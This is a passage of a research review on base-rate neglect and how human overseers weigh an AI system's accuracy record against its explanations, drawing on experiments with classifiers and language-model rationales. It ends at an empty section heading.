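People use a base rate more readily when it suggests a cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which participants judged whether a particular student had passed an exam. Some read that 75% of the class had passed, which suggests an easy exam, and others that 75% had failed, which suggests a hard one. Their estimates differed by 34 percentage points. In another version, the 75% came from a researcher who had chosen to interview mostly students who had passed, or mostly students who had failed. This incidental base rate gave no evidence about the exam's difficulty, and it moved the estimates by only 12 points. Tversky and Kahneman think the two base rates should have had roughly equal effects.

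The same contrast appears in their hit-and-run problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness says the cab involved was Blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of 15/85 and the likelihood ratio of 80/20 give a 41% chance that the cab was Blue, but people typically answer 80%. In another version, the companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of accidents, which let participants infer that Green drivers were reckless. The median answer then fell to 60%.

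A system's track record resembles a causal base rate. If an agent completes only 25% of a certain kind of task, the obvious inference is that it is bad at such tasks, which is a reason to doubt its next attempt. Overseers might therefore neglect track records less than participants neglected the number of engineers. But people can dismiss a surprising rate as an accident of sampling. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this happened when Nisbett and Borgida told participants how rarely people in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger. The low rate did not affect participants' predictions about individuals they then watched in short filmed interviews. An overseer who thinks a system's developers tested it on unusually hard cases could discount its record in the same way.

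Whether people neglect the base rate also depends on the kind of case evidence. Maya Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median answer was 48%, so people no longer discarded the base rate. She suggested that facts about intercoms, unlike an eyewitness's identification, are no more specific to the accident than the base rate is. A rationale written for one answer is much more specific than a track record, so by this reasoning people should readily neglect the record in favor of the rationale.

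People also give a base rate more weight when it varies from one problem to the next. An overseer who handles one system that is usually right and another that is usually wrong should therefore give track records more weight than someone who handles only one of them. But Tversky and Kahneman report that varying an attribute makes people give it more weight even when it is irrelevant. An experiment in which each participant sees both systems may therefore exaggerate how much people use track records in ordinary work.

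Presenting the statistics as counts helps for a different reason, which is that it makes the calculation easier. Tversky and Kahneman recount a problem that researchers gave to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Almost half of the respondents thought a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of being sick. Only 11 gave the right answer of 2%, which assumes that the test catches every case. In counts, 1 of 1,000 people is sick and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about 1 in 51 people with a positive result is sick.

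Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, made a similar problem easier without using counts. His thesis, part of which became a 2007 paper with his supervisor Joshua Tenenbaum, proposed that people reason well when they can fit each statistic into their understanding of what causes what. In his problem, 2% of women had breast cancer, and most women with cancer had positive mammograms. One version added that a woman without cancer had a 6% chance of a positive result. The other explained that 6% of women without cancer had a harmless cyst that looks like a tumor on the X-ray. In both versions, a woman with a positive mammogram has about a 25% chance of having cancer.

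| | Unexplained false alarms (76 people) | False alarms caused by cysts (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 21% | 39% |
| Answer typical of base-rate neglect | 25% | 4% |

Both versions of the problem stated the base rate of cancer in the same words. The only difference was that one version explained the false alarms, attributing them to cysts. Some answers that look like neglect of the base rate may therefore come from confusion about the false-alarm rate. But most people got the answer wrong even when they were told about the cysts.

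### How complete is the neglect?

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), a review by Jonathan Koehler, argues that psychologists have overstated the fallacy. In Koehler's reading of the experiments, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and they use them more when they have learned the rates from experience or when the rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. He also doubts that the textbook calculation is always the right standard, because real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, and ignoring one may do no harm if the details of the case already carry the same information.

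*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a commentary published with the review, described it as persuasive but suggested that Koehler might have overstated his case. Replying to another critic in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997), Koehler agreed that the conclusion drawn from the literature depends on which hypothesis one sets out to reject. In the lawyer and engineer study, for example, the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, which refutes the claim that people ignored the base rate completely. But that difference multiplies the odds by only 1.22, while Bayes' rule requires 5.44.

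Participants in the study also had to trust that the descriptions were drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argue in *Presentation and Content* that random sampling is crucial for people to see the task as revising a probability. The proportion of engineers is little guide to Jack's profession if someone chose his description for another reason. In fact, Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's description to be uninformative, and every participant read about the same five men. Participants who suspected this had reason to give the base rate less weight, but such suspicion doesn't explain why so many people get the medical problem wrong.

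Results have varied in experiments with uninformative descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky found that people neglected the base rate, while Ginosar and Trope, in a similar experiment in 1980, found that people relied on it alone. According to Tversky and Kahneman's own summary, uninformative details reduced people's use of the base rate in most studies but did not eliminate it.

### Explanations mistaken for evidence

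Jack's description was at least evidence about Jack, whereas an explanation may contain no evidence. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school and how they would show that their answers were right. Many replied with a plausible story, such as how a parent's lack of interest could lead a child to fail. This describes how the cause could work without showing that it does. Evidence would be a comparison of how often children fail when their parents are involved and when they are not.

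*Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) investigated why people give explanations in place of evidence. When Brem and Rips asked ten participants what evidence they would give for their opinions, 35% of the usable answers contained genuine evidence. When they asked ten others to imagine the ideal evidence, with access to any information they wanted, the share rose to 58%. Many people evidently know what good evidence looks like but give explanations when they lack facts.

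In a second experiment, 24 students rated the strength of arguments that the researchers had written. They gave explanations an average of 4.13 on a seven-point scale and genuine evidence 3.86. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the students did not rate the evidence higher. Brem and Rips concluded that people overrate explanations when they know too little about the subject or cannot think of alternatives.

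Overseers often meet both conditions. They may know less about a task than the system seems to, and the rationale they read supports a single answer. Hahn and Tešić, in *Argument and Explanation*, treat arguments and explanations as closely related but distinct. An argument gives reasons to believe a claim, while an explanation usually takes the claim as true and says why it holds. An AI rationale can read as either, so an overseer who asks why an answer is right may get a good explanation for a wrong answer.

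An overseer can make this mistake without neglecting the track record. If they overrate the explanation but still combine it with the record correctly, the explanation raises their odds that the system is right by too much, but it doesn't crowd out the record, which still shifts those odds by the full amount.

### Which base rate do AI users neglect?

When Mikhaylova and colleagues describe overreliance as base-rate neglect, the base rate they mean is that of the outcome and not the system's track record. For a system that flags sick patients, their formula is:

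P(sick | flag) = (recall × P(sick)) / (recall × P(sick) + false-positive rate × P(healthy))

Recall is the share of sick patients the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Both describe the system. The base rate, P(sick), is the share of all patients who are sick, which would be the same without the system.

Mikhaylova and colleagues describe another way to neglect the base rate, besides tacitly assuming even odds. A user may confuse the chance that a flagged patient is sick with the recall, which is the chance that a sick patient gets a flag. The formula shows how each mistake changes when the patients or the system change.

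| Patients and system | Correct probability | If the user assumes even odds | If the user answers with the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sick, recall 90%, false positives 10% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% sick, recall 90%, false positives 10% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% sick, recall 90%, false positives 30% | 14% | 75% | 90% |
| 5% sick, recall 60%, false positives 10% | 24% | 86% | 60% |

Neither user reacts when the disease becomes more common, but the first reacts to both of the system's error rates and the second reacts to its recall. They rely on the system too much even though they pay attention to how good it is. People who answer 80% in the cab problem similarly take the witness's track record as their answer and ignore how common each color of cab is. Correcting this kind of overreliance requires better information about the patients, and displaying the system's accuracy more prominently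 could even make it worse.

The system's track record is the neglected base rate only when the question is whether its answer is right and the evidence is its rationale. An overseer could neglect one base rate and not another. For example, a doctor might remember that a disease is rare but still let a fluent report distract her from the model's poor record.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose their model and an interface that would do the calculation for users, but they report no experiment. They cite earlier studies in which experience with an unreliable system lowered users' confidence but not their reliance on its suggestions. Kahneman and Tversky's participants behaved similarly when they read that their predictions would be right only 27% of the time.

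von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested how users' neglect of an outcome's base rate interacts with an AI system's own bias. Their 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from a model. They had read that colds were the most common of the three and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant saw 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with a model whose training data was about 90% dengue. The researchers chose cases so that both models were right exactly half the time.

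At the start, participants showed little neglect of dengue's rarity, and they chose it less often than a cold. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers count as neglect. Advice from the dengue-heavy model then made them choose dengue more often. Over the 60 cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice. With the balanced model, they came to choose dengue and influenza less often.

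The researchers conclude that biased advice amplified base-rate neglect. But participants never learned the true diagnoses, and one model repeatedly gave dengue as the diagnosis. Participants may have learned a new base rate from a bad source, by inferring that dengue was common among these particular patients. The researchers mention another possible explanation, anchoring, which is a pull toward a number or answer one has already seen.

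Each of the 46 participants used both models. When they began with a wrong diagnosis and the model had the right one, they switched to it 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy one. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. The gradual drift toward dengue is less certain, because the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan. They also label their tests of base-rate neglect exploratory. Each person gave 240 diagnoses, which are weaker evidence about people in general than single diagnoses from 240 people would be. Since neither model gave reasons and both were right equally often, the experiment cannot show whether rationales crowd out a track record.

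### How neglect and dilution differ

Neglect and dilution would affect trust differently in the earlier example, where two systems earned trust ratings of 90 and 20 on their track records alone. With dilution, people average the record and the rationale, so if they weight the two equally, the record has half as much influence as it did alone. With neglect, people judge only how good the rationale seems, and the record has no influence.

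| | Good system | Bad system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Neutral rationale, averaging | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Neutral rationale, complete neglect | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Persuasive rationale, averaging | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| Persuasive rationale, complete neglect | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Complete neglect of a system's record explains more overreliance than dilution does, because people who ignore the record trust a bad system with a persuasive rationale as much as a good one. But the averaging formula gives the same result when the record's weight falls to zero, and real neglect is usually partial. An experiment that measured only the gap in trust between good and bad systems could not distinguish strong dilution from partial neglect.

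A better test would compare a track record with a fact about the case. Suppose an engineer learns either that an agent's code is usually faulty or that this piece of code has failed a test. The experimenter then adds a paragraph that participants consider uninformative. Averaging predicts that both kinds of bad news will lose influence, as Robert's study hours did when participants learned about his tennis. Neglect predicts that the track record will lose much more influence than the failed test, because only the test is part of the case.

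The accounts also differ on what would make people give more weight to a system's track record. If people average the evidence, a detailed record should influence them more than a single percentage. If they neglect statistics that suggest no cause, extra figures should help less than one sentence about why the system fails, such as that it often misreads dates.

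## How people use an accuracy figure on its own

An explanation can crowd out an accuracy figure only if people would otherwise have used the figure. When people see an accuracy figure without an explanation, they often use it, though usually less than they should.

In an early test, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the others. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. In some conditions, they saw a label, "genuine" or "deceptive", from a classifier that classified 87% of the reviews correctly. The label came alone, with a statement of the classifier's accuracy, or with an explanation. One explanation was a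 heatmap that shaded the ten words that most influenced the classifier's prediction. Another was a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |

Participants without help did no better than chance, so they had little reason to overrule the classifier. They would have scored 87% by accepting every label. The accuracy statement closed about half the gap between 61.9% and that score, which is a large effect but still left them well below 87%.

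The heatmap helped nearly as much as the accuracy figure, although it gave no information about how often the classifier was right. People followed 78.7% of the labels with the real heatmap, 73.4% when the highlighted words were chosen at random, and at most 66% with the label alone. The 66% limit follows from their accuracy with the label alone and Lai and Tan's report that people followed correct labels at least as often as wrong ones. Irrelevant details pulled judgments toward the middle in the dilution experiments, but here they made people more willing to accept an answer, as weak support for it would. Lai and Tan never showed the accuracy figure and the heatmap together, so we can't tell from their results whether one weakens the other.

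In further conditions, participants saw an on-screen claim that the classifier's accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%, although its labels were the same as before. They followed fewer labels as the claimed accuracy fell, but the decline was small. Even a claimed accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, made them follow more labels than they did with no claim.

For another group, the sentence also said that 50% meant the machine "is correct 5 out of 10 times". This addition lowered trust, meaning the share of labels that people followed, by about 10%. Trust was then statistically indistinguishable from its level when no figure was given. Some participants may have taken the bare percentage as a sign that someone had tested the machine, without noticing that the result was poor.

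### How much influence is there to lose?

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used only true accuracy figures. Its 1,994 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some got no accuracy figure, and others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large earlier set of cases. The researchers built a model to match each figure and picked 40 cases on which all four models agreed, so only the figure differed between groups.

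He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that participants shown no accuracy figure gave final answers that agreed with the model's about 75% of the time. When they disagreed with the model at first, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time. Showing a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither rate, while showing 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

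The five-point increase understates the effect, because people often agreed with the model before they saw its answer. If nobody abandoned an answer that matched the model's, the rates imply that people already agreed with it in about 64% of cases. In the other 36%, high accuracy figures raised the rate of switching to the model's answer from 30% to about 44%. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

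Those 14 points are the influence that a rationale could crowd out. A four-condition test comparing a high accuracy figure with a modest one would need about 120 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that rationales had eliminated the figure's influence, and about 500 per condition to detect that they had halved it. These sample sizes are rough calculations from these rates and the reported effect sizes. An experiment comparing accuracy figures of 60% and 70% would probably find no influence to crowd out.

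A system's overall accuracy can influence people more than a number about the case at hand, although base-rate neglect might suggest the opposite. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) told participants a model's accuracy and showed them a confidence score for each prediction, which was the model's estimate of the chance that it was right. Higher confidence scores made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed them. Stated accuracy affected both. A written argument about the case may compete more strongly with the accuracy figure than a bare confidence score does.

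### When a figure makes people more cautious

An accuracy figure can also make people less likely to accept a system's advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and right about the other 50. One group had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another had read that 80% were correct, and a third had read no figure.

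In the second half of the assisted samples, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors on the misleading samples than students who had seen no figure. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize errors than accuracy, but their data give little support for this, since the two wordings had nearly the same effect. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less advice when they were given either an accuracy of 80% or an error rate of 20% than when they were given no figure.

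These results don't contradict Lai and Tan's, because in both experiments the accuracy figure moved people in the direction that would help them. Lai and Tan's participants could hardly judge the hotel reviews by themselves, so they would have done better to trust the classifier, which was 87% accurate, more than they did. The students could see which color was more common, so they did well to check the advice.

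The effect of an accuracy figure should also depend on what people assume without one. UC Irvine (2025) reports that users overestimate how accurate language models' answers are. A true but modest figure should therefore lower their trust, though it would raise the trust of someone who had expected worse. A group given no figure is a poor baseline for measuring the influence of a track record, because what people assume without a figure differs between experiments. Comparing a high figure with a low one avoids this problem.

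However, beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the students' behavior. After the task, they estimated how often the system had been wrong. The true rate was 17%, and the average estimate was 22% among students who had read no figure, 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. The students without a figure estimated the error rate best, yet they had followed the system's bad advice most often. Reading a figure may have reminded the others to look carefully at the sample.

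### Do people understand the number?

People may make little use of an accuracy figure because they don't understand it, don't compare it with their own accuracy, or doubt that it applies to the cases in front of them.

The "5 out of 10" result suggests that some people don't understand percentages. Counts also help in medical problems like the one at Harvard, but there they simplify a calculation, and understanding 50% accuracy doesn't require one. The count may have made it obvious that the machine was wrong as often as it was right.

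The loan study by He and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Its 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read both the accuracy figure and an analogy, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast. Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. Among those who read an analogy, people who felt comfortable with numbers relied on the system about as much as those who did not. Some participants said they had understood the percentage without the analogy.

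The analogies seem to have made participants less accurate. Those who read them were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read only the figure. The researchers suspect that thinking about unreliable forecasts or late trains made the risk of relying on the system more vivid. Some participants also distrusted what the system was being compared to. One wrote that weather forecasts were usually wrong, so an analogy meant to convey 75% accuracy must have conveyed a much lower figure to them.

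This study could have missed a modest effect. It had about 90 people in each of the first two groups, whereas Yin and colleagues had about 400 for each figure. Also, 75% is close to the 60% and 70% that made no difference to Yin and colleagues' participants. Still, if people made little use of the figure mainly because they misunderstood it, those who are good with numbers should have relied on the system more. Misunderstanding explains the strange result for a claim of 50% better than it explains why people ignore a figure of 75%.

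### Comparing the system with oneself

People have reason to accept the answers of a system that is 75% accurate only if they would do worse without it. In a pilot for the loan study, 20 people working without advice were right 43% of the time. In the main study, the system judged seven of the ten applications correctly, but participants who had its advice averaged 52%. The researchers infer that people overestimated their own skill. That would explain why a clearer figure did not help, but the researchers did not measure how accurate participants thought they were.

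Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, made the comparison easier. In one of their experiments, 162 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They could wait one second for advice from an algorithm, which they knew was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. Without help, students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but barely beat chance on hard ones. The best strategy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and use it on every hard one.

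The students used the algorithm sensibly on easy displays but too little on hard ones. They asked for advice on only 8% of easy displays. On hard ones, students who had practiced only with easy displays asked 30% of the time, and those who had also practiced with hard displays and seen their scores asked 40% of the time. Seeing how badly they did evidently made them more willing to use the algorithm. Overall, students were right on 61% of the hard displays, when they could have reached about 70% by always following the algorithm. The wait for advice may have deterred some of them, but students in an earlier experiment also scored only about 60% on hard displays with advice that appeared automatically and without a wait.

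Telling people that they are unlikely to beat a rule may not be enough to make them follow it. Liang and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others, in which participants looked at three of a student's grades and guessed whether the student had graduated with honors. They had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some also read that most people cannot beat the rule and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than it would have. They departed from it more often when they received feedback on their answers.

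Yin and colleagues found more encouraging signs. Halfway through their experiment, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the two numbers and trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy, which gave them a separate reason to doubt it.

### Will the figure hold for new cases?

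Developers measure accuracy on test cases, which may differ from the cases an overseer sees. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that a stated accuracy cannot faithfully show how far to trust a system when its new cases come from an unknown source. For example, a loan model tested in a boom may do worse in a recession. An overseer who suspects such a change is right to give the figure less weight.

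In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, people discounted an accuracy figure, apparently for this reason. The 757 participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. After 20 cases, they learned that it had been correct on either 55% or all of them. The stated figure still affected how often people followed the model when it had been perfect, but had no detectable effect when it had been right only 55% of the time.

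That response was reasonable. A model that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, so people who had read 90% should have concluded that the figure did not describe these cases. A model with 60% accuracy has about a 40% chance of doing that badly, so people who had read 60% had no reason to change their minds. The two groups should therefore have ended up with similar expectations, and their behavior was consistent with that. In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the figure still had some influence even after such a poor result.

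Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of calling it a bias when people follow a figure. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) criticizes two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues told workers that a model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class. The model's answers on 15 training cases were consistent with that figure. In the second experiment, its accuracy then dropped to about 60% because the researchers had trained it without three important facts about each student. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers without help, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias.

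Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the model, since they had been told it was accurate and had seen it perform well. They could have avoided losing accuracy when the model was wrong only by ignoring it completely, and then they would have lost its help when it was right. He thinks of the stated accuracy as a prior, a belief people hold before they see the evidence in a case. Whether they then make a mistake depends on how they revise that belief.

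This objection is sound, and it agrees with Guo, Wu and colleagues' point that accepting a wrong answer need not be overreliance. But a reasonable response isn't always the best one, and the workers had grounds for overruling the model in some cases because they could see the three facts it lacked, including how many hours a student studied. If Collins is right that following a credible figure is reasonable, people also need a reason to ignore one. Lai and Tan's participants had no obvious reason to reject the advice of a classifier with 87% accuracy, since they could do no better than chance on their own.

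Participants may have distrusted the experimenters. Collins notes that deception is common in experiments on people's use of AI, and that economists avoid it partly because it erodes participants' trust. Lai and Tan's figures of 50%, 60% and 70% were false, so anyone who discounted them was right to do so. Collins argues that researchers need a model of what a rational person would do with the same information before they can call a response biased. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) use such a model in a study of how people choose among AI systems of varying quality, comparing people's choices under different disclosure rules with those of an ideal Bayesian.

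Reasonable doubt about whether a track record applies to new cases can reduce its influence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an even chance that a developer's accuracy figure doesn't apply to her own cases, and would expect 70% accuracy if it didn't. She should then expect 80% accuracy from a system with a reported figure of 90%, and 65% from one with a figure of 60%. Her expectations differ by 15 points although the figures differ by 30, even though she has seen no rationale. Experimenters can check for such doubt by asking people, before showing them any rationale, how often they expect the system to be right on the coming cases. If people's expectations match the figures but they still accept both systems' outputs equally often, doubt about the figures is not the reason.

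## What explanations do to the acceptance of right and wrong answers

An overseer may be right to give an explanation more weight than an accuracy figure if the explanation helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters can test this by measuring how often people accept a system's right answers and its wrong ones, with and without explanations. If explanations raise both rates by the same amount, they have persuaded people to accept more answers without helping them tell which are right.

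Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many early studies could not show whether explanations helped people judge answers or only made them more compliant. They listed eight studies in which people did better with AI explanations than alone, but would have done better still by accepting every answer, because the system was more accurate than they were. Under those conditions, anything that makes people more compliant raises their scores. In one of the eight, Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, even highlighting random words made people follow more of the system's labels.

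Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system and ordinary people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The system answered 84% of the review questions and 65% of the LSAT questions correctly, and people working alone in pilot studies did about as well. About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who got advice saw how confident the system was, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.

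Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. But for book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people could easily spot most of the system's mistakes about books and so learned to rely on it less.

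### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted words are a cruder form of persuasion than a chatbot's written explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time, although participants did not know this. Responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

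| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only Theta's answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

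Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, with or without sources. Because Theta was right half the time, the gains and losses nearly canceled out, as they had for Bansal and colleagues. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7% without sources and lowered it from 52.6% to 51.5% with them. Sources alone improved accuracy more, because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

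A more forceful explanation does not necessarily make people follow it more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

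Participants followed the model's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The persuasive styles did not increase reliance further, and the effect seemed to taper off with the most extreme style, which also slowed participants down. No style changed accuracy. The explanations drew on facts that participants could already see, so Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument implies that they could have helped only by drawing attention to something participants had missed. The explanations apparently did not help in this way, since much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

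### How much a rationale reveals

To measure how informative rationales are, researchers need a task that people cannot easily do themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but could seldom solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

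The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Another saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working toward an answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth read that second model's arguments both for and against the answer.

A participant's acceptance of an answer can be evidence about whether the answer is right. Its likelihood ratio is the rate at which participants accept right answers divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The table also gives what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

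| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Likelihood ratio | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 40.9% |

Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates, with one-sided explanations raising acceptance from 61% to 75% for right answers and from 53% to 58% for wrong ones. The ratios are the same after rounding.

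Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped. They also claim that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with overall accuracy, which was 60.4% with either two-sided arguments or reasoning traces, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone.

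People accepted more wrong answers when they saw one-sided explanations, but only by about four percentage points. Each rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The likelihood ratios are also imprecise, with rough 95% confidence intervals of 0.9 to 1.4 for the answer alone and 1.1 to 1.9 for arguments on both sides.

All five ratios are small. If a system is right 40% of the time and an overseer accepts one of its answers, the probability that the answer is right should rise to 43% with a ratio of 1.1, 46% with 1.3 and 49% with 1.4. The system's track record should therefore still count for a great deal after someone finds the rationale convincing.

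Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The paper reports acceptance, accuracy and false trust separately for each rating, so readers can calculate how often participants found the explanations of right and wrong answers helpful.

| | Seemed helpful when the answer was right | Seemed helpful when the answer was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
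|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 1.02 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 62% | 1.06 |
| Arguments on both sides | 76% | 69% | 1.11 |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 1.22 |

The one-sided explanations were the most popular but the least informative. People found them helpful almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones, so the feeling of having understood was almost no evidence that an answer was right. People found reasoning traces helpful less often, but that feeling was better evidence of a right answer.

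People's reactions to the traces nevertheless made a large difference to what they accepted. They accepted 87% of answers whose traces seemed helpful and 36% of the others. In the first group, 55% of answers were right, compared with 44% in the second. Favoring the first group was not necessarily a mistake, because participants earned the same amount for every correct judgment. They should therefore have accepted an answer if it was more than 50% likely to be right, a threshold that lies between the two groups' accuracy rates. An overseer with a much higher threshold should reject both kinds of answer.

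### A study that found no rise in overreliance

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system that judged whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, they decided whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. They always saw the verdict, a certainty score and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

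The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the system's verdicts, right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. They may be right, but people who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts four points more often than people who read no explanations, about the same increase as for one-sided explanations of exam problems.

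The next table compares no explanation with explanations that argue for the system's answer. The rates for obscure facts are averages over responses with and without sources.

| | Right answers accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 70.3% → 79.1% | 73.2% → 79.9% |
| Exam problems | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
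| Fact-checking | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |

An average of the three studies, weighted by precision, suggests that explanations raise acceptance by about 8 points for right answers (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 11) and 6 points for wrong ones (2 to 10). These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's judgments as independent, and the three tasks differ a good deal. But the studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In all three, explanations made people more willing to accept answers in general, and any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was small.

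An explanation that is equally persuasive for every answer does harm mainly when the system is unreliable. If these increases also applied to a system that is right 25% of the time, explanations would lead people to accept about two more right answers and four more wrong ones for every 100 answers. For a system that is right 80% of the time, they would lead people to accept about six more right answers and one more wrong one.

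In all three studies, the system was right half the time, so they cannot show whether the increases would be the same for reliable and unreliable systems, or whether explanations weaken the influence of a system's track record.

### Arguments on both sides

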